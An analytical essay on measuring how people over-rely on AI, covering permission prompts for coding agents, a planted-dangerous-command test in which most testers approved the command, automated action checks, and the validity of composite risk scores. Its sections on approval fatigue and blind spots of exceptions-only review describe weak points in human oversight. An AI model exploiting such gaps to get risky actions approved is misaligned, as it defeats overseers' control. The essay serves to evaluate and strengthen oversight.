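More automatic approval and more interruption could both result from one change in how people supervise an agent, even though the first looks like growing complacency and the second like growing vigilance. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions individually, she intervenes by interrupting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that part of the shift may come from people configuring the product to suit their preference for independence as they become familiar with it. People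 who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

Interruptions per action may have fallen even though interruptions per turn rose, because an agent that needs no permission can do more in each turn. If a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains twenty, the new user interrupts once in 100 actions and the experienced user once in 222.

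Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. Whether it is one depends, as with any low override rate, on how many of the commands deserved rejection. The 97 per cent also excludes every action taken without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some time switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

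Anthropic therefore ran a kind of planted-error test. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a practice environment, and at some point it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because the planted commands were dangerous throughout.

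Anthropic was making the case for replacing these questions with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so their refusal rate of 13.6 per cent may understate how often developers would refuse such commands. Even if developers refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the commands. The check and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the check alone, because the testers mostly refused commands that the check also blocked.

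The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. A rejection may only mean that the user wants a detail changed, and plans are longer than single commands and easier to have an opinion about. Still, a user who argues over the plan and then approves every command is supervising the agent where her judgement is most useful, but she would look careless if researchers measured only how often she approves commands.

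#### When a person sees only the exceptions

The automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking permission for each action. While the check is running, the user reviews only exceptions, so her approval rate doesn't measure the same thing as it does when she is asked about every action.

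Suppose the insurer has an agent that settles small claims and takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 50 are harmful. At first a clerk approves every action. Later, software sends her only the actions it flags as suspicious.

| In 10,000 actions | Clerk approves every action | Clerk sees referred actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions she sees | 10,000 | 200 |
| Harmful actions among them | 50 | 40 |
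| Actions she rejects | 300 | 60 |
| Harmful actions she rejects | 10 | 32 |
| Approval rate for what she sees | 97% | 70% |
| Share of all actions that go ahead | 97% | 99.4% |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 40 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

Her approval rate falls from 97 to 70 per cent, while the share of all actions that go ahead rises to 99.4 per cent. A manager could use the first figure to claim that supervision had become stricter and the second to claim that it had almost stopped. Neither rate includes the figure in the last row, which is the one that matters.

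The clerk stops 32 of the 40 harmful actions that the software refers to her, or 80 per cent. Another ten never reach her, so no measure of her behaviour will reveal them. Whoever chose the software and decided what it should refer is responsible for those ten. The insurer therefore has to test the referrals separately from the clerk. Ordinary audits are slow because an auditor would have to examine about 2,540 of the 9,800 actions that nobody looked at, chosen at random, for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the ten. The insurer can test far fewer actions by planting harmful ones in a copy of the system and recording whether the software referred each one, whether the clerk stopped it, and whether she did so before the money left the account.

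## Combining indicators into one score and setting thresholds

The insurer could now have an error pass-through rate, a log of review times, results from planted errors and a trend in unaided accuracy. These may disagree. For example, a team might catch most planted errors while its unaided work gets worse. A manager who can send only one team for training will want a composite score to rank the teams. To build one, she has to choose the indicators, a common scale, the weights, a rule for combining them and the cut-offs, and decide how the stakes of each team's work should count. Most of these choices can change which team ranks worst.

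Statisticians have long argued about whether to combine a country's indicators into one score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two camps. One believes a single score can capture something real and gets policymakers' attention. The other would stop at a good set of indicators, because it considers any weighting of them arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute, and says that building a composite depends more on the modeller's craft than on accepted scientific rules.

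### Choosing the indicators and a common scale

The handbook recommends defining what the score should measure before choosing the data. Upheld complaints belong in the score if the insurer wants to know how many wrong decisions reach customers, but not if it wants to know whether clerks check the AI's advice, because the number of complaints also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Some indicators measure nearly the same thing. Short review times and unopened documents are both signs of haste, so a score that includes both counts haste twice. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that two strongly correlated factors provide little more information than one of them alone. But correlation alone doesn't justify dropping an indicator. The OECD gives an example from one index, in which the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have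 a website had a correlation of 0.88 but may still describe different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

Indicators that move in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged. A clerk who always switches to the AI's answer, one who never does and one who decides by coin toss all average 50 per cent across RAIR (how often staff accept correction) and RSR (how often they defend a right answer). The insurer's staff average 54 per cent. This average is a fair measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, but it does not show whether they follow the AI too much or too little.

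Indicators in seconds, percentages and counts also need a common scale before anyone can add them up. A usual method gives the lowest value among the teams a 0 and the highest a 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If scores are scaled between the lowest and highest teams' pass-through rates, and those rates are 50 and 90 per cent, a team at 70 per cent scores 0.5. When a new team joins with a rate of 30 per cent, the 70 per cent team's score rises to 0.67, although its clerks work as before. Fixed reference points avoid this. Staff who accept everything let through 100 per cent of the AI's errors, while the ideal decision-maker in the claims example, who sees only the AI's flag, lets through 55 per cent. On a scale from 55 to 100, the insurer's 70 per cent becomes 0.33. This is fairer to the staff than 0.70, but the insurer has to recalculate the scale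 whenever it gives them better information.

### Arithmetic on "low", "medium" and "high"

Many organisations skip the measurements and ask managers to rate each factor as low, medium or high. Such a scale is ordinal, so it ranks the ratings but doesn't show whether the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high. Krisper therefore objects to adding or multiplying the ratings, which people do once they replace the words with numbers.

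Suppose one team has one high and one low rating, and another has two medium ratings. The table shows each team's total under three different ways of assigning numbers to low, medium and high.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | One high, one low | Two mediums |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

All three sets preserve the order of the ratings, so the ratings give no reason to prefer one set over another. But the teams tie under the first set, one team looks worse under the second, and the other team looks worse under the third.

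A risk matrix has a similar problem. It is a grid of event frequency against severity, with a risk label such as "medium" in each cell. Krisper repeats an example by Anthony Cox, a prominent critic of these grids, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency class, but the larger spill is more severe, so the ten-pound fault gets the label "high" and the one-ounce fault gets "medium". Yet the small spills total 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. In the same way, an insurer that rates a wrong €40 payment as negligible could overlook 500 of them a month, a total of €20,000, and worry about a single error of €5,000.

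According to Krisper, Cox found that matrices can rank risks worse than chance, and the danger is greatest when the factors are negatively correlated. The factors in office decisions are often negatively correlated, because small claims are common and large ones are rare.

Krisper also criticises an engineering method that multiplies ratings of a failure's severity and other factors by a rating of how easily people can detect it. He objects that detecting a hazard does not make it less severe. That is true when someone finds a mistake after the money has gone, but if a supervisor finds it beforehand, detection reduces the expected loss, and a score should take it into account.

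He recommends replacing the matrices with estimates of real quantities, using ranges where the exact values are unknown. His research group was developing a tool for this, so he was not neutral, but the advice is sound where an organisation has data. Without data, a made-up probability of 3 per cent is no better than the word "low". Labels still work for sorting cases into groups, as long as nobody does arithmetic with them.

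### Weights and the rule of combination

The weights in a weighted sum determine how much change in one indicator offsets a change in another, though people tend to read them as ratings of importance. If the pass-through rate has a weight of 0.6 and the decline in unaided accuracy has a weight of 0.3, a team can offset a one-point increase in the first by reducing the second by two points. Managers who set weights should therefore decide what tradeoffs they would accept, such as how much loss of skill they would tolerate for one fewer error in a hundred.

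The OECD describes several ways to collect experts' opinions on how to weight indicators. In one, experts divide 100 points among the indicators, which works for no more than about ten or twelve of them. Different weighting methods can give quite different results. In an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights from a method that compares indicators in pairs, though Finland came first with every method. Equal weighting is also a choice about what matters, since a score with three indicators of haste and one of missed errors gives haste three quarters of the total weight.

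The rule for combining indicators matters as much as their weights. Suppose three teams are each scored from 0 to 1 on the risk of letting AI errors through and the risk of losing the skill to work unaided. Team A scores 0.9 and 0.1, team B scores 0.5 and 0.5, and team C scores 0.8 and 0.7.

| Rule | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean of the risks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
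| Geometric mean of the safety scores, turned back into a risk | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A and B tie on the average of their two risks. A looks safer than B by the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two risks multiplied together, but worst of all by the maximum. The tie also depends on weighting the risks equally. If the first risk gets even slightly more weight than the second, A looks worse than B.

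The geometric mean penalises lopsided scores only when high values are good. The handbook recommends it to people who want to limit how far a strength can make up for a weakness. In its example, one country has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another has 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, so the lopsided country scores lower. With risks, high values are bad, so the same formula gives a lopsided team a lower combined risk than a balanced team with the same average. A team with risks of 0.9 and 0 would have a combined risk of zero. To penalise lopsided teams, the insurer has to subtract each risk from 1 to get a safety score, take the geometric mean of the safety scores and subtract the result from 1, as in the third row.

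Whether a strength should offset a weakness depends on how the indicators are related, so no formula can decide it. If a clerk reviews claims quickly but catches nearly all planted errors, her catch rate should outweigh her speed, because it directly tests whether she notices mistakes and review time is only a hint. Offsetting makes no sense when the indicators concern different people or different harms. A team's careful work on windscreen claims doesn't help an injured customer whose claim it wrongly refused. The OECD considers both the average and the geometric mean unsuitable in such cases. The insurer can instead set a minimum for each indicator or use the maximum risk.

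Multiplying indicators is right when a harm requires several conditions at once. The INFORM Risk Index, which humanitarian organisations use to compare countries, applies this reasoning to hazard and exposure. The JRC explains that there is no risk without physical exposure, however severe the hazard. Likewise, over-reliance on advice that is never wrong would cause no wrong decisions, though it might still erode skills.

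The handbook advises builders to vary these choices and see whether the ranking changes. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) did this for INFORM in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the audit, the scores and risk categories were robust to changes in the weights, the rule of combination and the method of filling gaps in the data. This doesn't show that the index predicts disasters. Of the three teams, only B and C keep the same order under any weights and any sensible rule. C always ranks worse because both of its risks are higher than B's.

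### Stakes and cut-offs

How likely staff are to over-rely and how much harm results are separate questions, and teams can rank differently on them. For wrong advice that staff let through, the harm is

expected loss = recommendations × AI error rate × pass-through rate × average cost of an error

Suppose the insurer compares a team that handles windscreens with one that handles injuries.

| In one year | Windscreens | Injuries |
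|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 20 |
| Error pass-through rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 800 | 6 |
| Average cost of an error | €50 | €20,000 |
| Expected loss | €40,000 | €120,000 |

The injury team is far more vigilant, yet its few remaining mistakes cost three times as much. A manager should use the pass-through rate to decide which clerks need training and the expected loss to decide where to add a second reviewer. With only a combined score, she might send the injury team for vigilance training even though it is already the more vigilant team. The injury team's expected loss is also less certain, because a single €100,000 error would nearly double it. A full account would also include the losses from rejecting correct advice.

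A cut-off is easiest to defend when it is based on a decision about what to do, such as whether to train a team. If training costs €2,000 per team and prevents a quarter of the expected loss, it pays for itself once that loss exceeds €8,000. Both teams' expected losses are above this amount. A cut-off such as "0.7 is high risk" has no comparable justification unless somebody has shown what happens at scores above 0.7.

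With any cut-off, a small difference in score can change the class a team is put in. Krisper describes a car safety standard in which one borderline rating can move a component into a lower class and halve its development cost, which gives the rater a strong reason to be generous. Chance can also move a score across the cut-off. If a team lets through 57 of 81 planted errors, the interval runs from 60 to 79 per cent, so a cut-off at 65 would put the team in the worse class without good evidence that it belongs there. It would be better to add a class for teams whose interval includes the cut-off, and to test those teams again.

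### Amplification and dependency

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes four indices meant to separate systems that improve people's work without weakening their skills from systems that gradually replace their reasoning. In the table, *H* is the accuracy of staff alone, *A* that of the AI alone and *T* that of the final decisions. *B* is the larger of *H* and *A*. For the insurer, *H* = 0.80, *A* = 0.90 and *T* = 0.875.

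| Index | Formula | Claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | (*T* − *B*) ÷ *B* | −0.03 |
| Dependency Ratio | *A* ÷ *T* | 1.03 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − Dependency Ratio | −0.03 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | Change in *H* ÷ time between tests | Needs a second test |

The Amplification Index is a reasonable summary of whether the combination beats the better of its two parts, but the Dependency Ratio does not measure dependency. If the insurer's staff ignored the AI altogether, *T* would fall to 0.80 and their ratio would rise to 1.13. In Di Santi and Florida's own simulation, too, the simulated people who never used the AI had the highest ratio, 1.481, while those who always used it had 1.000. Di Santi and Florida correctly explain that a ratio above 1 means the combination does worse than the AI, not that the AI contributes too much, but this makes the ratio's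 name misleading.

They also give bands, which they call heuristic. A ratio below 0.5 counts as human-dominant, 0.5 to 0.8 as balanced, and 0.8 to 1 as AI-dominated with a risk of delegation. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio cannot fall below 0.9, because *T* is at most 1. Even a team that decided every claim correctly would therefore count as AI-dominated. Whenever the AI is more accurate than the staff, the first three indices can all be calculated from one another, so reporting all three gives no more information than reporting one.

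The drift rate is the most useful of the four because regular tests without the AI can measure it. A fall in unaided accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent over two years is a drift of −2 percentage points a year. In the simulation, however, the drift rate barely differed between the groups, averaging −0.0004 for full delegation and 0.0001 for the other two, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.004 in each. Di Santi and Florida calculated it at the end of the simulation, when those who always delegated had presumably lost most of their skill. People with no skill left have a drift of zero, so an organisation also needs to compare each result with the person's accuracy before the AI was introduced.

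Nobody has yet validated these indices on people. Di Santi and Florida say their simulation tests only whether the indices can separate different patterns of use, and they leave studies of real users to future work. They do not merge the four indices into one score, and they say no single index is sufficient.

### A sum for company boards

Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic* does produce a single score. Hubert Pun, a professor at the Canadian school, developed it with the school's executive education arm so that leaders without technical training could sort their company's AI projects. They rate each project from 0 to 1 on three scales:

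governance readiness = *R* + *S* + (1 − *C*)

Ivey Business School's *In the AI race, the best brakes win* (2026) defines the terms. Reversibility (*R*) is the ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover before the harm becomes permanent. Stewardship (*S*) means that one named person is responsible for the system's output and can challenge it. Criticality (*C*) is the damage a failure could do, which depends on the use. The same AI system may produce a meeting summary and a legal notice to customers, which may carry very different risks.

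A project with a total below 1.0 is red and should pause. A project with a total from 1.0 to 1.9 is yellow and needs more safeguards, and one with 2.0 or higher is green. Two further rules limit how far one rating can offset another. A project is always red if *R* and *S* are both 0.4 or lower, and it can be green only if both are at least 0.6.

These rules are a sensible addition to a plain sum, but they can miss projects that should be red. Suppose nobody can reverse the system's errors (*R* = 0), the damage would be as bad as possible (*C* = 1), and a highly capable person is in charge (*S* = 1). The total is 1.0, so the project is yellow, and the rule for red does not apply because only one of the two ratings is low. Yet by the school's description, a project is red if recovery is too slow or the consequences are too significant. A board could fix this by making any critical project red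 when either rating is 0.4 or lower.

The formula also adds stakes when it should multiply by them. Being able to undo an error matters far more when the error could ruin a customer than when it spoils a meeting summary, but an extra 0.2 for reversibility changes the sum by the same amount in both cases.

The diagnostic does not measure over-reliance directly. Its stewardship rating is an executive's opinion about whether someone challenges the output, and the planted-error tests described earlier could show that opinion to be wrong. Ivey Business School reports no test of whether projects rated red fail more often than those rated green. The diagnostic's most useful instruction may be that leaders should rate a project independently and then compare answers, since a large spread is a warning.

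### Probability times damage

The online *Delegation Risk Calculator* avoids the problem of adding up labels, because it works in dollars. For each way in which an AI system could fail, the user enters a probability and the damage. The calculator multiplies them and adds up the results:

delegation risk = sum of (probability of failure × damage)

In its example, a customer-support chatbot has four possible failures.

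| Failure | Damage | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | $10,000 | 1% | $100 |
| Leak of customer data | $50,000 | 0.1% | $50 |
| Wrong answer | $500 | 5% | $25 |
| Crash or endless loop | $1,000 | 2% | $20 |

The total of $195 a month is well within a budget of $500, but the example does not specify whether the probabilities are per month, per conversation or per some other unit. If the chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of giving a wrong answer each month, it makes one mistake every 20 months on average, and no chatbot is that accurate. If the chance is 5 per cent per conversation and there are 1,000 conversations a month, wrong answers alone cost $25,000 a month. Anyone who uses the calculator has to choose the unit first, then multiply by the number of occasions.

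A user who is over budget can add "human gates", which require a person to approve risky actions. How much this helps depends on how heavily that person relies on the AI. If reviewers let through 70 per cent of errors, as the insurer's staff do, the gate reduces the cost of wrong answers from $25 to $17.50. A user who assumed that reviewers catch nearly every error would enter a cost close to zero. Users therefore need to measure the share of errors that reviewers let through, because the calculator cannot supply it.

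*Delegation Risk*, an overview of the same method, applies it to a research assistant with three AI components and a total risk of $1,770. It then adds a check that catches 99 per cent of malicious software, which lowers one risk from $100 to $1. The new total should be $1,671. The overview gives $671, which is the total if the $1,000 risk from ordinary faulty software also disappears, but it describes the check as catching only malicious software.

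It also multiplies "trust" levels along a chain of components, 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, and concludes that about 19 per cent of the possible damage comes back to the person in charge. If the trust levels were probabilities that each link works, and failures were independent, 19 per cent would be the chance that at least one link fails, not a share of the damage. Neither the calculator nor the overview reports a comparison of its estimates with actual losses, so the formula is best used to find which assumptions matter most.

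### When uncritical staff score "excellent"

Cabitza and colleagues label ranges of scores on their measure of appropriate reliance, which counts changes in confidence as well as decisions. A score of 0.6 or more is excellent, 0.5 to 0.6 very good, 0.4 to 0.5 good, 0.3 to 0.4 fair, and 0.2 to 0.3 poor. They call scores below 0.2 insufficient and suggest corrective measures.

The insurer's staff could fall into the lowest or highest band, because their score ranges from 15 to 90 per cent depending on how their confidence changes. The table compares them with two other imaginary teams that decide the same claims.

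| Team | Disagreements settled correctly | Confidence when the AI agrees | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual staff | 150 of 250 | Never changes | 15% | Insufficient |
| Actual staff | 150 of 250 | Always moves the approved way | 90% | Excellent |
| Staff who settle every disagreement correctly | 250 of 250 | Never changes | 25% | Poor |
| Staff who always follow the AI | 175 of 250 | Always rises | 90% | Excellent |

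The third team handles contrary advice perfectly but gets a "poor" rating. The fourth team gets an "excellent" rating, although it accepts all the AI's advice, including all 100 errors, and becomes more confident whenever the AI agrees with it, even in the 25 cases where both are wrong. A hospital that used these bands to decide which teams need training could train the third team, which is the better one, and not the fourth.

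Cabitza and colleagues do not derive the cut-offs from patient outcomes or any other result. They propose, as a next step, testing whether the measure predicts anything in live clinical work. Until someone runs that test, the words attached to the cut-offs only name ranges of the score and give no reason to act. An organisation that likes the measure should at least report the disagreements separately from the confidence ratings.

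### Errors that many staff make together

An average can also hide how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 clerks each make one decision, each with a 10 per cent chance of error. On average, 10 decisions will be wrong. If the clerks err independently, the number will usually be between about 4 and 16. If they all follow the same AI, there may be no errors nine times in ten and 100 errors the tenth time, which still averages 10.

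Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student essay for the Cambridge–McKinsey Risk Prize, makes this the centre of an argument about AI in companies. It uses a standard formula for the variance, a measure of how widely the number of errors varies:

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of decisions, *p* the chance that each is wrong, and *ρ* the average correlation between the errors. For the 100 clerks, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 3 when *ρ* is zero and about 17 when *ρ* is 0.3, but the expected error rate is the same in both cases.

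Hatmi simulates a company of 200 employees who defer to AI without any safeguards. Average errors fall by 38 per cent, but losses in the worst quarters rise by 56 per cent. He rightly calls this a stress test, not a forecast. He assumed that 8 per cent of quarters bring a crisis and that the AI becomes less reliable in those quarters. Large losses in bad quarters are unsurprising given that assumption and a workforce that mostly follows the AI, and their size depends on numbers he chose.

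He also argues that collective error must rise when AI makes people's errors smaller but more alike, but under the theorem he relies on, it rises only if diversity falls by more than the average squared error does. In that theorem, the squared error of the average of many people's estimates equals their average squared error minus their diversity. If AI lowers the average squared error from 100 to 50 and the diversity from 60 to 20, collective error falls from 40 to 30. The theorem has little bearing on a claims office, because nobody averages the clerks' answers.

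A pass-through rate alone doesn't show how much a second reviewer would help, because that depends on whether reviewers miss the same errors. If staff let through 70 per cent of errors and miss them independently, a second reviewer lowers the rate to 49 per cent. If everyone misses the same 70 per cent, for instance because the AI misreads a new invoice form in a way that looks right, a second reviewer doesn't lower the rate at all. The insurer can test for this by giving the same 100 planted errors to two clerks who work separately. If each misses 70 and 49 get past both, their misses are independent. If 63 get past both, a second reviewer would lower the pass-through rate only from 70 to 63 per cent, and better information on the screen would probably help more.

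Hatmi suggests making errors less alike by having employees record their own judgement before they consult the AI, or by spreading the work across several AI suppliers. In his simulation, the first remedy lowered the worst losses more. He cites research in which leading models shared 60 per cent of their errors, so a second supplier would be a less independent check than it seems.

### A profile of separate indicators

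The insurer does not have to combine the indicators into one score. It can report a short profile that gives each indicator in its own unit, with an interval. These are the figures for the 1,000 claims.

| Indicator | Result | 95% interval | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error pass-through rate | 70% | 60 to 78% | Whether the AI's errors need a further check |
| Rejection of right advice | 6.1% | 4.7 to 7.9% | Whether staff waste good advice |
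| RAIR | 69% | 61 to 75% | Whether staff accept correction |
| RSR | 40% | 30 to 51% | Whether staff defend right answers |
| Accuracy of initial decisions | 80% | 77 to 82% | Whether staff could work without the AI |

The profile shows over-reliance and under-reliance separately, whereas a sum might let one offset the other. Its intervals also show which figures are imprecise, but they are calculated as if errors were independent. If many clerks fell for the same few mistakes, the true uncertainty is larger.

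A single number still has advantages. Someone who has to choose one team for training will combine the indicators anyway, if only in her head, and a written formula lets others see how she did it and object. When a dozen indicators are reported separately, a few will improve by luck in any quarter, and a manager can report only those. A combined score with weights fixed in advance prevents this. Combining can also reduce noise. If four indicators measure the same habit equally well and their random errors are independent, their average has half the random error of each.

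That last advantage depends on the indicators measuring the same thing, and for over-reliance they often don't. Missed errors, lost skill and wasted good advice have different causes and need different remedies. The insurer would therefore do better to base decisions about its staff on the profile, and to set a minimum for any indicator on which a weak result shouldn't be offset by strong results on the others. If it needs one number to divide a budget, the expected loss in euros is better than a weighted score, because an accountant can later compare it with what the errors cost.

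## Checking whether a score measures over-reliance

Whether the insurer reports a profile or a single number, it needs evidence that the figures measure over-reliance, and how much it needs depends on what it wants to conclude. Suppose a team let through 57 of 81 planted errors. If a manager concludes that the team lets through about 70 per cent of the AI's real errors, she assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. If she also concludes that the clerks are careless and refuses them a bonus, she assumes that the result isn't due to something else, such as a heavy caseload or a confusing screen. The estimate could be accurate even if the clerks don't deserve to lose the bonus.

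Measurement theorists such as Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), therefore apply validity to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not to a test or number in itself. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, agrees, and advises people to set out their claims as an argument that includes every assumption between the test result and its use. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, add that validity is always a matter of degree. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, say that people should recheck validity whenever they use a measure in a new context, and that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence.

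According to Messick, a measure can be too narrow, because it leaves out part of the concept, or too broad, because something outside the concept affects the result. A score for over-reliance is too narrow if it counts accepted errors but misses clerks who have stopped reading the files. It is too broad if it rises whenever the claims get harder. Messick thinks every measure has both faults to some extent, so the insurer has to find out how large they are.

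### Coverage of the concept

Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a measuring instrument, which makes it hard to know what they are measuring. They recommend writing an explicit definition first, then deciding which observable events it covers, and then building the instrument. A written definition also lets people without technical training object to it. In an example about measuring text that demeans social groups, members of those groups might notice that the definition omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Similarly, the insurer's clerks might notice that its score omits AI summaries that nobody compared with the file.

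To test coverage, the insurer can ask experienced staff who haven't seen the formula to collect 30 past incidents that they agree were over-reliance. The insurer then checks which incidents would have raised the score. Suppose that in ten, a clerk accepted the AI's advice without opening the file, and the advice happened to be right. A score based on wrong decisions would miss those ten, a third of the incidents. The insurer should then add an indicator that covers such cases or give the score a narrower name, such as "missed AI errors".

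Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used the older scheme that Raees and Papangelis call the "traditional" view, which ignores the person's initial decision. Ten used the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues.

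Suppose a clerk's initial decision is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the clerk keeps it. This counts as over-reliance in the traditional view, is excluded in the appropriateness view, and is "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view. A clerk with many such cases could therefore have the highest over-reliance score in one study and show no over-reliance in another.

Jacobs and Wallach note that some research traditions require a single definition of a concept before anyone measures it. They consider it more practical to state which definition a measure uses, since people may never agree on how to define concepts such as fairness. The insurer can likewise state which definition of over-reliance its score uses.

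### Repeatability and agreement between raters

If a clerk's habits have not changed, her score should stay about the same. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A formula based on his students' test results gave him 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. It is hard to believe that his teaching improved that much in a year.

The insurer can test repeatability by giving each clerk two sets of similar planted errors in the same month and correlating the results. If clerks differ only by luck, the correlation will be close to zero. If they really differ, the correlation to expect is

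expected correlation = true variance ÷ (true variance + variance from luck)

Suppose the clerks' true pass-through rates average 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the true variance is 100. With ten planted errors per clerk in each set, luck adds a variance of about 200, and the expected correlation between sets is only 0.33. With 40 errors in each set, luck adds about 50 and the correlation rises to 0.67. A score can therefore be repeatable for teams, which see many planted errors between them, but close to useless for ranking individual clerks.

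A change in someone's score does not always count against the measure. Jacobs and Wallach point out that most adults get shorter as they age, so a later height measurement can differ from an earlier one and still be correct. A clerk who has seen which planted errors she missed may do better next time because she has learned from them. Clerks should therefore do both sets in the same month, with no feedback in between.

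Scores can also depend on arbitrary dates. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that measured income over a rolling month. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could count both as one month's pay and cut their benefit. The insurer can recalculate its monthly scores with months that begin on the 15th. If many teams change rank, the ranking depends too much on when the month starts.

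Some indicators require a person's judgement, such as whether a clerk can explain a decision. Two auditors should then rate the same files separately. Suppose they rate 100 explanations, each fails ten of them, and they agree on only four of the failures. They agree on 88 of the 100 files, which sounds good, but two auditors who failed ten files at random would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

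kappa = (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.33

A kappa this low is a reason not to use the ratings, because whether a clerk fails depends largely on which auditor she gets. The insurer could write clearer instructions and try again. A language model that rates files needs the same test, especially since different models have given the same chat history very different scores.

### Agreement with other measures

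Two measures of the same thing should agree, but they can also agree because they share a fault. For example, review times and counts of unopened documents may come from the same log. If the log misses files that clerks read on paper, both measures will make a careful clerk who does so look hasty. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguish agreement between similar methods, which shows reliability, from agreement between very different methods, which is evidence of validity.

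They also require a measure to differ from measures of other things. They test this by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each classmate more than any particular trait.

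The insurer could do the same with over-reliance and general carelessness. It would measure over-reliance with planted errors, and carelessness with simple slips, such as mistyped policy numbers, in work done without the AI. Supervisors would also rate each clerk on both. The correlations in the table are invented.

| | Over-reliance (test) | Carelessness (test) | Over-reliance (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
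| Carelessness (test) | 0.30 | | |
| Over-reliance (rating) | 0.20 | 0.22 | |
| Carelessness (rating) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Supervisors' ratings of over-reliance agree most closely with the same supervisors' ratings of carelessness. If the over-reliance ratings were valid, they would agree with the planted-error test better than with anything else in the table. The supervisors seem to be giving their general opinion of each clerk in both ratings. The planted-error test may still be sound, but these ratings can't confirm it.

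A low correlation can also be due to chance. With ten planted errors per clerk and the figures above, even a perfect second measure would correlate with the test at only about 0.58. The insurer should therefore check repeatability first, or it may reject a good measure for correlating poorly with a noisy one.

Later statisticians built more complex versions of Campbell and Fiske's method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these versions often fail to produce a solution and that experts disagree about how to specify them. It proposes a new version that keeps the original guidelines. An insurer with four measures can learn most of what it needs from a simple table of correlations.

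Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can create a false sense of security. Two scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending would probably agree if both used arrests in place of crimes, but both would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes. Likewise, the insurer learns little from its score agreeing with a vendor's "engagement score" unless the vendor has shown what that score measures.

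### AI accuracy, case difficulty and workload

A score for over-reliance should not change just because the supplier improves the AI. The override rate fails this test, since it fell from 8.5 to 6.6 per cent in the earlier example although the staff behaved as before. The insurer can test any other formula by recalculating the score with a different AI error rate and the same staff behaviour. The error pass-through rate stays the same in this test, but it may still rise in practice because a better AI probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to catch.

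Differences in difficulty can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the insurer audits 100 AI errors in each of two teams.

| Errors let through | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 10 of 20 (50%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Hard to spot | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| All | 82% | 63% |

Team X does better than team Y on both easy and hard errors, but team Y looks much better overall because team X receives most of the hard ones. To test for this, the insurer can give both teams the same set of planted errors. If the ranking reverses, the original scores reflected the mix of claims each team received.

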